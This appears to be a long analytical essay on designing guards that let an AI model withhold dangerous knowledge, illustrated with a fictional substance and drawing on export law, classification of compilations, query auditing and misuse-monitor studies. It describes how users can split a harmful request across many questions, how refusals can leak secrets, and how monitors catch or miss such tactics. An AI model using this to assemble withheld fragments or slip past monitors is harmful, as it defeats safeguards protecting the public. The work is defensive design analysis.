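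### A manuscript that needed a licence

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a manuscript submitted to a journal generally counts as published, but Dutch officials reached the opposite result under European rules. In 2011 a group led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, and wanted to publish the work in *Science*. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript abroad required an export licence, because the European Union's dual-use rules control technology related to the virus. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper that June.

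The medical center went to court over whether it had needed a licence. The European rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a Dutch district court ruled for the government, finding that the research had a practical aim and was therefore not basic. The court also rejected the center's argument that the public-domain exemption applied because the work relied on methods already published.

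In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such a manuscript needs a licence. The 2013 reasoning therefore has no force as precedent, and no higher Dutch court has replaced it.

The American and Dutch approaches differ mostly over timing. Controls on the paper could be useful only before *Science* printed it, while a handful of editors and reviewers had the text. The American rule gives up that chance to protect scientific exchange. That may be good science policy, but a developer shouldn't copy it into a guard. If a user pastes in an unpublished manuscript and asks for help with the method, the manuscript may count as "published" under the EAR even though hardly anyone has seen it.

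A result can rest entirely on published techniques and still be new, because someone had to choose the techniques and make them work together. If an AI safeguard checked each technique separately, the check would show that all of them are public, but that is weak evidence that the result is public too.

### Whether the exemptions suit an AI model

Lawmakers created these exemptions largely because of free speech and the limits of what a government can enforce, not because published information is harmless. That is the main objection to a developer adopting the exemptions whole and letting the guard pass anything already published. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, exempted gun books in the same document that called easy access to printable-gun files a "grave concern". It explained that libraries and universities may already hold such books and that it did not want to regulate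 them.

Neither reason applies to an AI company in the same way. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it doesn't stop a private developer from declining to repeat what is in a library book. Enforcement is also easier for a developer, which only has to control what its own model gives out, while a government would have to find every copy of a book.

Even in export law, publication doesn't remove every restriction. Stony Brook University warns that sending publicly available information to a country under embargo may still require a licence. The rule about known purposes also still applies to a guard, so a library reference doesn't entitle a user to help once they have said they are making the dangerous form of corvane.

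The reply to the objection is practical and doesn't depend on the First Amendment. Withholding what anyone can look up inconveniences legitimate users considerably and does little good. A nurse, a student and a warehouse manager all lose time, while someone with bad intentions can use a search engine. The refusal may even help that person by showing which fact the developer thought important. Users who then find the same fact in an encyclopedia will also take later refusals less seriously, including justified ones.

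This reply is persuasive when anyone really can look the information up, but it gets weaker as the search gets harder. A number in the third result of an ordinary search and a number in a footnote to an unscanned thesis are both published, but only someone who knows the field well is likely to find the thesis. A model trained on both texts could produce either number in a second. The legal category covers both because it was meant for deciding what people may share, but a developer needs to know how much its model would help.

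Published evidence on this last point is limited. O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the relevant passage, so their test did not cover searching for it. A better comparison would give one group of volunteers a search engine and another group the search engine plus the model, then measure how far each gets. The public-domain argument is about the difference between the groups. That difference will change with each new model, so a result from an old model should not reassure anyone for long.

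Information is also available in practice if people can download an AI model that readily provides it, even if no book contains it. A developer could reasonably take that into account, but should be wary of doing so too quickly, because a weaker model may give a wrong answer that its user can't recognise as wrong. And if every company treats its competitors' answers as proof of availability, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

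### Grading availability

A yes-or-no test is therefore the wrong shape for a guard. Four questions do better:

1. Can a person find this particular information?
2. Who can find it?
3. How much effort and skill does it take?
4. Would the requested answer remove that effort?

The person writing the specification should answer the first three for each withheld element in advance, because a guard can't do a literature search in the few seconds it has. The search has to be for the element itself, since a hundred web pages about corvane glazes do not make the fifth step public. It also has to check whether a reader could recognise the right answer. If twelve old papers give twelve temperatures for the fourth step and only one works, the knowledge of which one to use is still not public.

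The useful measurement is how long a person without special training takes to find the information and become reasonably sure of it. A specialist's time is worth recording separately, because a fact that takes a chemist ten minutes to find may be out of a beginner's reach. The legal standard of "generally accessible" doesn't capture this difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, counts university libraries as open to the public, even though a person who can enter one may not be able to understand its books.

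The guard then has to consider the fourth question for each request. Some answers only repeat what is in a source. Others choose between sources, correct a mistake, fill a gap or turn a description into something ready to use. Answers of the second kind can be valuable even to a user who already has the source. For example, a user might paste in a page whose fourth step is too badly printed to read, and want only that step.

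For corvane, the grades might look like this. They apply only to elements on the withheld list, and only when the user has shown no harmful purpose.

| Where the element is | Who can find it and be sure of it | If the answer only repeats it | If the answer chooses, corrects or converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and standard textbooks | Almost anyone, in minutes | Allow, and reconsider whether it belongs on the list | Block if the result is ready to use |
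| A handbook in ordinary libraries | A working potter, in an afternoon | Usually allow | Block |
| One paper among many that contradict it | A specialist, after weeks | Block | Block |
| An unconfirmed leak or forum post | Anyone can find it, but only an expert can tell whether it is right | Block, because repeating it confirms it | Block |
| Nowhere outside restricted files | Nobody without access | Block | Block |

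Developers will disagree most about how much weight to give the second row, because an afternoon in a library is a small obstacle to a determined person but a large one to somebody acting on impulse. The entry includes the word "usually" because the answer should depend on how severe the harm would be. A developer might count a fact about picking locks as public if it can be found in an afternoon at a library, but insist on something closer to an encyclopedia for a fact about a weapon that could kill thousands.

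The test has a problem that the legal rule does not, because people use language models to save effort and nearly every good answer saves some. A guard that treated saved effort as suspicious in itself would flag translations, summaries and most homework. The guard must therefore check a question against the specification first, and apply the test only if the question touches a withheld element. It does not apply the test to questions about general science or the listed neighbouring tasks.

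It is also less predictable. A researcher who relies on the EAR can tell that a library book is exempt without asking anyone, but a potter can't know how the developer has graded a particular handbook. The developer could make it more predictable by publishing the first row as a firm rule that the model will repeat what is in encyclopedias and standard textbooks unless the user has revealed a harmful purpose. This would give slightly less protection, but outsiders could check whether the model follows the rule.

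Grades go out of date as well. A newly scanned archive can suddenly make an obscure paper easy to find, and a site can go offline. The developer therefore needs to repeat the searches periodically, and sooner when users report that a refused fact is widely available. Giving the guard its own access to a search engine might be easier, but if the guard finds the fourth step on an obscure site and lets the model cite the page, it has done the user's searching. The results of any such search should inform the verdict but not appear in the reply.

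The potter's storeroom question does well on this test. The damp limit is in ordinary potters' handbooks, a potter can find it in an afternoon and has good reason to trust it, and the answer only repeats it. If the limit turned out to be a keystone element, a developer would still have to decide whether its availability in a library handbook is reason enough to give it out.

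## Deciding about fragments that are harmless alone

Nobody can make the dangerous form of corvane from the damp limit alone. Most facts about the treatment are just as useless on their own, so a guard that judges each answer separately could approve all of them and reveal the whole procedure. American officials who protect government secrets have argued about this since at least the 1950s. Some hold that harmless pieces stay harmless however many a person collects, while others think a collection can be secret even if none of its pieces is.

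Arvin Quist, a classification officer at a nuclear site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made a detailed case for the first view in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991), a report he wrote for the Department of Energy. The Federation of American Scientists has a later version with the same title on its website.

### At least one piece has to stay secret

Quist starts from a Department of Energy rule, which officials sometimes call the keystone principle, that forbids dividing classified nuclear information so finely that every component, including the context, is unclassified. Quist compares the information to a secret photograph cut into puzzle pieces. If all the pieces were unclassified, anyone could reassemble it, so at least one key piece has to stay secret.

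It follows that a collection of truly open items can't reveal a secret. If it does, somebody earlier opened an item that should have been classified. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, told its staff much the same in 1958. Quist recommends classifying the item that gives the secret away. If only the collection is classified, anyone can gather the items again, and staff who see officials guarding something obviously public will take other markings less seriously.

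For an AI developer, the keystone principle is mostly a check on the specification. An expert lists the pieces that together produce the withheld outcome, marks the ones the model may give out, and asks whether those are enough to produce it. If they are, the developer has to withhold at least one more. The corvane specification passes because someone with only the first three steps ends up with a dull glaze.

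Unlike a government, a developer rarely controls the fragments. Once other people have published enough of them, the developer can withhold only the work of putting them together.

### Collecting, selecting and linking

Some collections of information take only patience to compile. Quist's examples include a township map drawn from public land records and a table of road distances between a state's cities, either of which a clerk could prepare. Quist thinks officials should never classify such a collection if its parts are open. Quist considered an exception for collections that took great effort, but rejected it because effort without expertise adds no information.

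An expert who picks the reliable figures out of a hundred published ones adds information. The FAS chapter gives technical handbooks and scientific review articles as examples of such work. The expert's addition may be secret, and officials judge it like any other information. Similarly, an American appeals court held in 1965 that a process made entirely of well-known parts can be a trade secret if the combination is unique and gives its owner an advantage.

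Quist also quotes Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidance that officials may classify the fact that a collection is complete for its purpose, or that it represents an official evaluation. Suppose a user pastes in a list of corvane steps gathered from forums and asks whether anything is missing. The answer "no" contains no chemistry, but the user learns from it that they can stop searching and start work.

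The clerk and the expert are harder to separate when a language model does the work. A clerk told to copy every public record does so, but a model asked what people have published about corvane picks a few sources out of hundreds and puts the most relevant first, although the user never asked for expert judgement. The guard therefore has to check the answer as well as the question. If the model has dropped the eleven wrong temperatures and kept the right one, it has done an expert's work, even if the user worded the request innocently.

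Officials treat associations, or links between items, as a separate case. FAS's *Classification of Associations of Information*, another chapter of the same work, explains them with examples. A shipment of a part that anyone can buy may reveal something about a secret product if the contractor receiving it makes only that product, but it reveals little if the contractor makes many. If a secret project's manager is on a report's distribution list, the list can reveal what the project is interested in. A specialist's visit to a laboratory can do the same, so Manhattan Project scientists often travelled under assumed names.

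A guard can miss an association between two pieces of information because each piece is already known. Suppose a user asks, "Is the drying temperature in my handbook also the temperature for the fourth step?" The number is public, and the user already has it. But answering "yes" would reveal a setting that the developer has withheld, and a guard that checked only whether the number was public would allow that answer.

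### Judging each item as an expert would read it

According to the FAS chapter, officials judging whether an item is harmless must assume that the recipient is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information the government has already released. If a secret depends on two facts and the first has been released, officials must judge the second as someone who knows the first would see it. The second fact may then be secret even if it seems as unremarkable as the first.

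Quist suspects that the Defense Department ran into trouble partly because its staff mark documents paragraph by paragraph. Staff who judge each paragraph separately can miss what two paragraphs reveal together, and then have to mark the whole document secret to correct the error. Quist admits that this explanation is oversimplified. A guard that scores an answer one sentence at a time could similarly miss what the sentences reveal together.

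A beginner may gain more than an expert from a basic technique that the expert learned years ago. It would therefore be safer for an AI model to imagine two readers, a specialist who knows everything public and a novice who knows almost none of it, and to go by whichever gains more. This test is stricter than the government's rule, and it only works alongside the specification's list of open subjects, because otherwise every chemistry lesson would count as help for the novice.

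### Officials and judges who classify collections

The current rules give officials more room than Quist would. The Obama administration's order lets them classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship". The previous order had the same wording. In 2008, FAS reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to consider using this power because so much data was passing through unclassified networks. FAS called the practice disputed and open to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgement than ordinary classification.

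Quist and the order both accept that a link between items can be secret. They disagree about collections where nobody has added anything and a pattern becomes visible once the items are side by side. Quist would say that some of those items should never have been open, while the order lets an official classify the collection and leave the items open.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), as amended in January 2025, a person who takes an extract from a document classified by compilation has to consult the explanation on the document to decide how to mark the extract. If the explanation isn't enough, the person has to ask whoever wrote the document. An AI developer that withholds a combination of open facts should likewise explain why in its specification, because nobody could work out the reason from one of the facts.

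American courts have mostly sided with the officials. Judge Cowen's appeals court opinion in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982) describes how a reporter for *The Daily Oklahoman* and the paper's publisher sued for Army documents giving four ratings for each of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation described the ratings of a single unit as unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, partly because different people could otherwise get them by each asking about one unit. The Army answered that it would have noticed such requests and refused them. The appeals court accepted this and reversed the order, giving the Army's sworn statements "the utmost deference", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1982).

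*Taylor* supports classifying collections less strongly than its outcome suggests. According to the FAS chapter, the Army changed its regulation immediately after refusing the request to make even one unit's ratings Confidential. Quist recommends this remedy, and the Army would have had less reason to adopt it if classifying the collection had been enough.

In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense*, Becker (1987) considered a Quaker organisation's request for the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, which listed research reports every two weeks. No single entry was secret, but the Department said that a person who looked at all of them could infer where American weapons research was heading. Becker agreed that this could justify withholding the bulletins.

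Becker then distinguished several ways such a collection could do harm. The dates might reveal how events had unfolded, in which case the Department could delete the dates. A reader with enough entries might guess the whole picture, in which case the Department could release fewer entries. A specialist might draw conclusions from the summaries of related reports, in which case deleting the summaries might be enough.

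The parties disagreed about how many entries had summaries. The Department's expert found them in 74% of 12,334 entries in a computer file, but the committee's expert read four of that year's 26 bulletins and found very few. Becker sent the case back to settle this, and suggested that the trial court also check which entries were already listed in a catalogue in public libraries. A dissenting judge saw no point in counting summaries if the titles alone revealed the secret.

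Both decisions rest heavily on deference to military experts, so they are poor evidence that the experts were right. Becker's analysis is more useful to a guard than the outcome, because it shows that refusing the whole request may be unnecessary. If a potter wants every paper on storing corvane, the guard could provide an alphabetical list without commenting on which papers matter.

### Twenty-three silos

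Deciding whether a collection is secret by counting its items requires a cutoff. The FAS chapter cites a puzzle from a 1982 article in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are secret, leaving it unclear whether a list of 23, or 499, would be secret. Some guides protected any "substantially complete" list of certain equipment, which one official could read as 75% and another as 99%. Picking a percentage in effect created a new rule, which staff who only apply the guides have no authority to do.

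A precise threshold would be clearer but easy to get around. If a list of silo locations became secret at 23 entries, 23 people could ask for 22 locations each and together cover all 500. Quist quotes a better answer that the Atomic Energy Commission gave in 1959 for shipping records that each showed a trivial quantity but together revealed a significant total. It told staff to keep enough of the records secret that the rest, taken together, would not be revealing. Under that rule, if 300 of the 500 silo locations would be revealing, officials would have to keep at least 201 secret.

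Counting works for silos because each location is worth about as much as any other. The steps of a procedure differ in difficulty, so someone with nine steps out of ten may have nothing usable if the missing one is hard, while someone with two may be nearly finished if the rest is school chemistry. A guard that allowed each user five facts about corvane would cut off a potter with six questions about glazes but help a stranger who needed only one fact.

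### Why harmless items can add up to harm

Quist also argues from arithmetic that a collection of unclassified items does no harm. If a Confidential item has a harm score of 1 and an unclassified item a score of 0, the scores of any number of unclassified items add up to 0.

The argument fails when items complement each other. If a safe needs two keys, for example, each key scores 0 because it opens nothing alone, but the pair opens the safe.

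What matters is the marginal contribution of an item, meaning how much closer it brings a person to the withheld whole given what that person already has. Let S be the set of pieces the person has, and let H(S) be a score from 0 to 100 for how close that set brings them. The marginal contribution of another piece, a, is then:

H(S with a) − H(S)

For the safe, H is 0 with no keys, 0 with either key alone and 100 with both. The first key adds 0 − 0 = 0 for a person with no keys and 100 − 0 = 100 for a person who already has the second, so no single score for the first key can be right for both people.

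Quist could reply that the expert-reader rule already deals with this, and the reply is largely right. Once the first key is public, an official has to judge the second as it would look to someone who has the first, so it scores 100. If officials release items one at a time and score each against everything already released, the scores add up to the harm of the whole, and if they are all zero, the total is zero. So the argument works if "unclassified" means harmless to someone who has everything already released, but not if it means harmless alone, which is all a guard checks when it judges each answer by itself.

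The FAS chapter recognises that disclosing several secrets can also do less harm than the sum of their separate harms. Disclosing a hundred codes for the same computer system does little more damage than disclosing one, so officials should not count them as a hundred separate secrets. The Atomic Energy Commission described the opposite effect in a 1950 letter, warning a contractor that two or more Secret documents might together give Top Secret information. Quist quotes the letter as an example of improper classification. The remedy, giving whole filing systems Top Secret protection, may have been clumsy, but the Commission was right that documents can reveal more together than separately.

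In a footnote, Quist concedes a further problem with how officials weigh risks against benefits. The risks of several answers can add up even when the answers only repeat the same benefit. Suppose five answers each carry a risk of 2, and each gives a potter the same benefit of 5, which is knowing how to store corvane safely. Each answer passes by itself because 5 is more than 2, but together they carry a risk of 10 for a benefit that is still 5.

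Nobody can measure H precisely, but experts might agree on three grades, such as no real help, some help, and enough to finish. The guard also doesn't know what else the user has, and should not assume the worst. The U.S. Department of Justice describes a 1982 ruling that let the Navy withhold a list of drugs supplied to Congress's doctor. The list named no patients, but the trial court thought one drug "could be the missing link" for someone who already knew something about a member's health. An appeals court later required more than a mere possibility.

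The appeals court's approach is better for a guard, because almost any fact is the missing piece for somebody. The guard should consider what is publicly available and which pieces the user has shown, including those from earlier conversations if it can track them. It should not assume the user has every withheld piece except one.

### Three routes to the same result

A withheld outcome often has more than one method, and then there may be no single keystone element. The following example is an original illustration and does not come from Quist or any other source. Suppose there are six pieces of information, A to F, and a person can reach the withheld outcome by any of three routes:

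- A, B and C
- A, D and E
- C, D and F

No piece belongs to all three routes. If the developer withholds only A, a person can still use C, D and F. If it withholds only C, they can still use A, D and E, and if it withholds only D, they can still use A, B and C. Withholding both A and D blocks all three routes.

We can compare what A and D are worth to different people by scoring each person on the route they are closest to finishing. A person scores 0 with at most one piece of any route, 20 with two pieces of the same route, and 100 with a full route.

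| Pieces the person has | Score now | Gain from A | Gain from D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B and C | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C and F | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B, C, E and F | 20 | 80 | 80 |

A guard that tested A and D on a person who had no other pieces would find both harmless, as in the first row. The last row shows an expert reader who has every piece still available when the developer withholds A and D. Either one would complete a route for that person, so the developer can't release one and rely on withholding the other.

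A and D aren't the only pair that works. Six of the fifteen possible pairs block all three routes, so the developer can choose the one that causes the fewest false refusals. Suppose legitimate users ask about the pieces this often each month:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 300 | 900 | 25 | 60 | 500 |

Withholding A and D blocks 65 legitimate questions a month, while withholding A and C blocks 940. The keystone principle only requires the developer to withhold enough pieces, so the developer can choose which ones.

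The choice also depends on what is already public. If D is in every encyclopedia, withholding it achieves almost nothing, and the workable pair that blocks the fewest legitimate questions is A and F. Withholding them blocks 540 legitimate questions a month, more than eight times as many. If no workable pair remained, the developer would have to refuse to help people assemble the pieces instead.

The list of routes is the weak point because it may be incomplete. If someone discovers that B, E and F also work together, withholding A and D no longer protects anything, and the guard will keep answering questions about all three. Strong models make such discoveries more likely. The developer should therefore have experts look for new routes before each release, and should probably also use its own best model, under restricted access.

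### Help that uses only public information

Arms export law already has a rule that covers assembling public information. Under ITAR, an American company needs the State Department's written approval for an agreement to provide a "defense service", which includes helping or training foreigners to design, make or use a defence article. Section 124.1(a), as reproduced by Lexaris, applies this requirement even when "all the information relied upon" is in the public domain. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a licence for technical data doesn't cover technical assistance without separate approval.

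An engineer who spends a week with a foreign team may use only textbooks, but still knows which chapter matters, notices when the team has misread it and tells them what to try next. A language model can do much of this for anyone with an account. So a developer that copied the public-domain exemption from export law without the assistance rule would leave out the part that covers this kind of help.

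The assistance rule would be far too broad for a guard if the developer applied it to whole subjects, since every tutor helps people use public information. ITAR applies the rule only to assistance with defence articles. A guard should likewise apply it only to assistance with the withheld outcome, so that a potter can still get full help with rescuing a damp sack.

The government has also tried to stop an individual from publishing such work. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article about the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, and said it was based on unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers nuclear weapons information even if the government neither owns nor controls it. It argued that the article was dangerous partly because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before. In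 March, Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that wouldn't work.

In September a newspaper published a letter by another amateur researcher that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the ban was lawful, so *The Progressive* is weak legal precedent.

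Warren was still right to consider how much trial and error the article would save a country that already had capable scientists. The ban lasted about six months, partly because other people could assemble the same pieces and had learned from the lawsuit that it was worth doing. An AI model's refusal attracts less attention than a lawsuit, but if many people have the skill to put the pieces together, refusing to do it for them will at best delay them. Refusing protects more when that skill is rare.

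### Two tests for the guard

Two tests cover most fragments. The first is whether the user asks for a keystone element, or for one of a set of pieces that the developer has to withhold together, such as A and D. The second is whether the user asks the model to select, order or correct open pieces so that they lead to the withheld outcome. The second test also covers requests to confirm that a collection is complete or that two facts belong together.

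A question that meets either test should be blocked. The second test has to mention the outcome because good teaching also involves selecting, ordering and correcting.

| Question | Asks for a keystone element | Asks for assembly towards the withheld outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the fourth step take? | Yes | No | Block |
| Which of these twelve notes matter for the dangerous form, and in what order? | No | Yes | Block |
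| Here are my steps for the dangerous form. Is anything missing? | Perhaps | Yes | Block |
| Can you list every paper on corvane storage alphabetically? | No | No | Allow |
| What order should I do these steps in to rescue a damp sack? | No | No | Allow |
| How damp can a storeroom get before corvane starts to change? | No | No | Allow |

The storeroom question passes because the damp limit is not a keystone element. Someone who didn't know the limit could still start the change by leaving a sack out in the rain. If the treatment worked only within a narrow range of damp that few people knew, the exact range would be a keystone element and the question would not pass. But if every potters' handbook already gave that range, withholding it would block nobody, and the developer would do better to protect the fourth and fifth steps.

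## Keeping track of what has already been answered

A user who asks "And how long does the next one take?" may mean the next glaze firing or the fifth step of the corvane treatment. The guard needs a record of earlier questions and answers to distinguish the two, and to assess how much a new answer would add to what it has already given.

The guard doesn't need a record of past answers in the simplest case, where the developer always withholds the same steps of a procedure, such as the fourth and fifth. It then doesn't matter how many of the other steps a user has collected. A record becomes valuable when two facts, P and Q, are each useful to potters and dangerous only together. Suppose that each month 400 potters ask for P alone, 300 ask for Q alone and 10 ask for both. Without a record, the developer has to withhold one fact from everybody. Withholding Q means refusing 310 people, compared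 with 410 for P. With a record, the guard can give each person whichever fact they ask for first and refuse only the 10 who come back for the other. This works only if the facts are hard to find elsewhere, and two people with one fact each can still put them together.

### Question, conversation and account

| Scope of the record | What the guard can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Single question | The wording and any pasted text | A purpose the user stated earlier, and the pieces they already have |
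| Conversation | Earlier messages, answers and refusals | Everything in yesterday's conversation |
| Account over time | Patterns across weeks of conversations | Other accounts, other companies' models, and which person is typing if several share the account |

A person can divide one harmful request into several, so checking more of the conversation should catch more misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors, which are programs that score a conversation for signs of misuse as it proceeds. In one part of the test, simulated users spread harmful tasks over several requests to an AI agent, which carried them out. With each monitor limited to flagging at most 10% of the harmless conversations, one that read only the assistant's current message caught 78% of the harmful conversations, and one that read the whole conversation so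 far caught 96%.

Those two monitors also had different instructions. The first judged the assistant's latest action, while the second judged what the requests added up to. A fairer comparison is with another monitor that saw the whole conversation but still judged only the latest action. It caught 94%, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra context.

The monitors did much worse on timing. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful action and the completion of the task. The monitor that caught 96% gave a timely flag in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the highest rate for any monitor was 50%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A guard that flags too early refuses questions that may well be open.

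These figures are encouraging about context but are weak evidence about withheld knowledge, because the tasks were things like stealing passwords. A single model wrote all the conversations, and Pramod and colleagues say the results don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them. A real service also couldn't act on flags for 10% of its harmless conversations.

A guard with an account-wide record can't reread months of messages before every answer, but it could use summaries instead. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) describes a monitor that summarises each interaction separately, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. The monitor is based on a method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. For corvane, each summary could list the elements of the specification that the answers touched on, such as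 P.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

Database researchers worked on a similar problem decades ago. A hospital might let researchers ask for totals and maximums while protecting each patient's own figure. With query auditing, the system refuses a question if the answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal a protected value. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which detects a leak afterwards, from online auditing, which checks each question as it arrives. A guard needs online auditing, which can prevent the leak.

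The obvious way to do online auditing has a flaw. Suppose a database holds three protected numbers, a, b and c, and the system has already given this answer:

max(a, b, c) = 9

Someone then asks for max(a, b).

- If max(a, b) is 9, the person learns that a or b is 9 but not which, and c could be anything up to 9. No single value comes out, so the system answers.
- If max(a, b) is less than 9, then c must be 9. The answer would reveal c, so the system refuses.

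The system refuses only when c is 9, so anyone who knows how it works can infer from a refusal that c is 9, which is what the refusal was meant to hide.

Shmatikov gives an even worse case, credited to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. The system has answered that three numbers add up to 15, and someone asks for the largest. Answering would reveal an individual value only if all three numbers were 5, so a refusal reveals all three.

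Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable auditing* (2005) and published a journal version as *Denials leak information* (2013). A simulatable auditor decides whether to answer from the past questions and answers and the new question, without looking at the protected values. In the strict form of the method, it refuses if any set of values that fits the earlier answers is one where answering would reveal a protected value. Here, a = 7, b = 2 and c = 9 fits the first answer, so the auditor refuses max(a, b) whatever the real numbers are. Because the person asking could have predicted the refusal, they learn nothing from it.

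This approach leads to extra refusals. If the real numbers are a = 9, b = 4 and c = 1, the auditor refuses even though the answer, 9, would have been harmless. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest, two-thirds of these refusals are unnecessary. In the example with the sum, the auditor always refuses to give the largest number because of a single dangerous combination.

American officials have met this problem when answering requests for records. A journalist once asked the CIA for records about a secret project involving the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. Admitting that it had such records would have confirmed the project, so the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" their existence, according to the Office of Government Information Services (2024). The Department of Justice allows this reply only when a confirmation or denial would itself reveal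 protected information. An agency also has to give the reply when it has no records, or people will infer from it that records exist. The Department of Justice has acknowledged that the reply would be effective only if agencies used it for a wide range of requests, which would greatly limit public access to records.

### What carries over to a language model

Suppose a user guesses a temperature for the fourth step and asks whether it is right. If the model answers "no" to wrong guesses and the guard steps in only when the model is about to answer "yes", a refusal reveals that the guess is right. The guard should therefore refuse every guess at that temperature, right or wrong, before the model answers. It still has to check the model's answers to other questions, but it should refuse any question that plainly asks for a withheld element without waiting for an answer.

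Full simulatable auditing is harder to copy. In a database, the rule can be public because only the values are secret, but part of the corvane specification is secret too.

A simulatable guard would therefore have to decide from the public half alone and treat all five steps alike. It can do this once a user has shown that they want the dangerous form. Doing it for everyone else would block the potters' open questions about drying and grinding, so in practice refusals will still leak some information.

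The mathematics doesn't apply here either. An auditor can work out which numbers fit the earlier answers, but nobody can list everything a person might know after reading a page of advice about kilns. If the model gave a wrong answer, the record will also include a piece the user doesn't have. The guard can only roughly record which elements it has released.

Outside knowledge causes still more trouble. Shmatikov gives an example with four secret values and three answers:

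x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

A person who knows that each value is either 0 or 1 can work out all four, while a person who thinks they could be any numbers can't work out any of them. If z were 0, x and y would both be 1 and w would have to be −1, which is impossible. So z is 1, x and y are 0, and w is 1. Both people received the same answers, but one also knew that the values were limited to 0 and 1, which the database never disclosed. A guard has the same problem with a novice and a chemist, because its record includes the model's answers to them but not what they have read.

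### What OpenAI carries between conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes one kind of record kept across conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier messages that may bear on a serious risk. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

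In internal tests on difficult cases spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% where the risk was harm to others and by 39% where it was suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention, because an error in a summary can affect how the model treats someone in later conversations.

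OpenAI said then that it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable widely released model at the time, reported tests of "safety context", which combines safety signals from different conversations. The tests again covered only self-harm and violence. They are weak evidence about how the method would handle requests for withheld knowledge, because people in distress often show some sign of it, while a request for one more harmless fragment may contain no warning sign.

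OpenAI describes account-wide measures for biology and cybersecurity. An account that passes a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban it. OpenAI can also set a stricter refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra for higher-risk accounts. In cybersecurity, the model then withholds most of the dual-use help it normally gives, and OpenAI's monitors take in more context for these users. In biology, the model scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses at the stricter boundary, but that score doesn't account for the legitimate questions it refuses.

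Switching boundaries is simpler than tracking fragments because the guard doesn't need a record of which pieces a user has. Once a user is flagged, the guard applies a stricter boundary to all their related questions. But this depends on flagging the right users. A flagged user may also notice that the model now refuses questions it used to answer, and work out that something in their history caused the change.

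### Keeping the conversations

A guard can't use a record the developer has deleted, and many businesses want their data deleted. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Anthropic instead introduced a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic later said it would soften the rule by letting companies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

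OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated programs look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only each alert's category and severity. In August OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start rolling it out more widely in September. It doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

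This limits who can read the conversations, but a program still analyses them. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, because OpenAI's staff can't read a flagged conversation to see whether the alert was wrong. A customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the content that the system kept private.

A developer could store less by replacing the conversation with a note such as "received P on 3 March". The note is enough for the guard and reveals much less about the potter. But nobody can then check the note against the original. The developer also has to decide how long to keep it. If notes expire after a month, someone can get around the guard by waiting longer, but keeping them for years means holding records on many harmless people.

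### Specialists who ask a lot of questions

Counting questions or fragments is a poor way to measure risk. An inspector who visits potteries, for example, might ask sixty questions about corvane in a week. The guard should therefore record only withheld elements and attempts to assemble them.

Even then, specialists will ask about more elements than other people do. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work, which is one reason it has expanded verified access. Human review also helps. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with violence, explains that reviewers consider flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time because automated systems can miss intent and nuance. A reviewer who reads the inspector's conversations will probably recognise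 the job, but only if the developer has kept those conversations.

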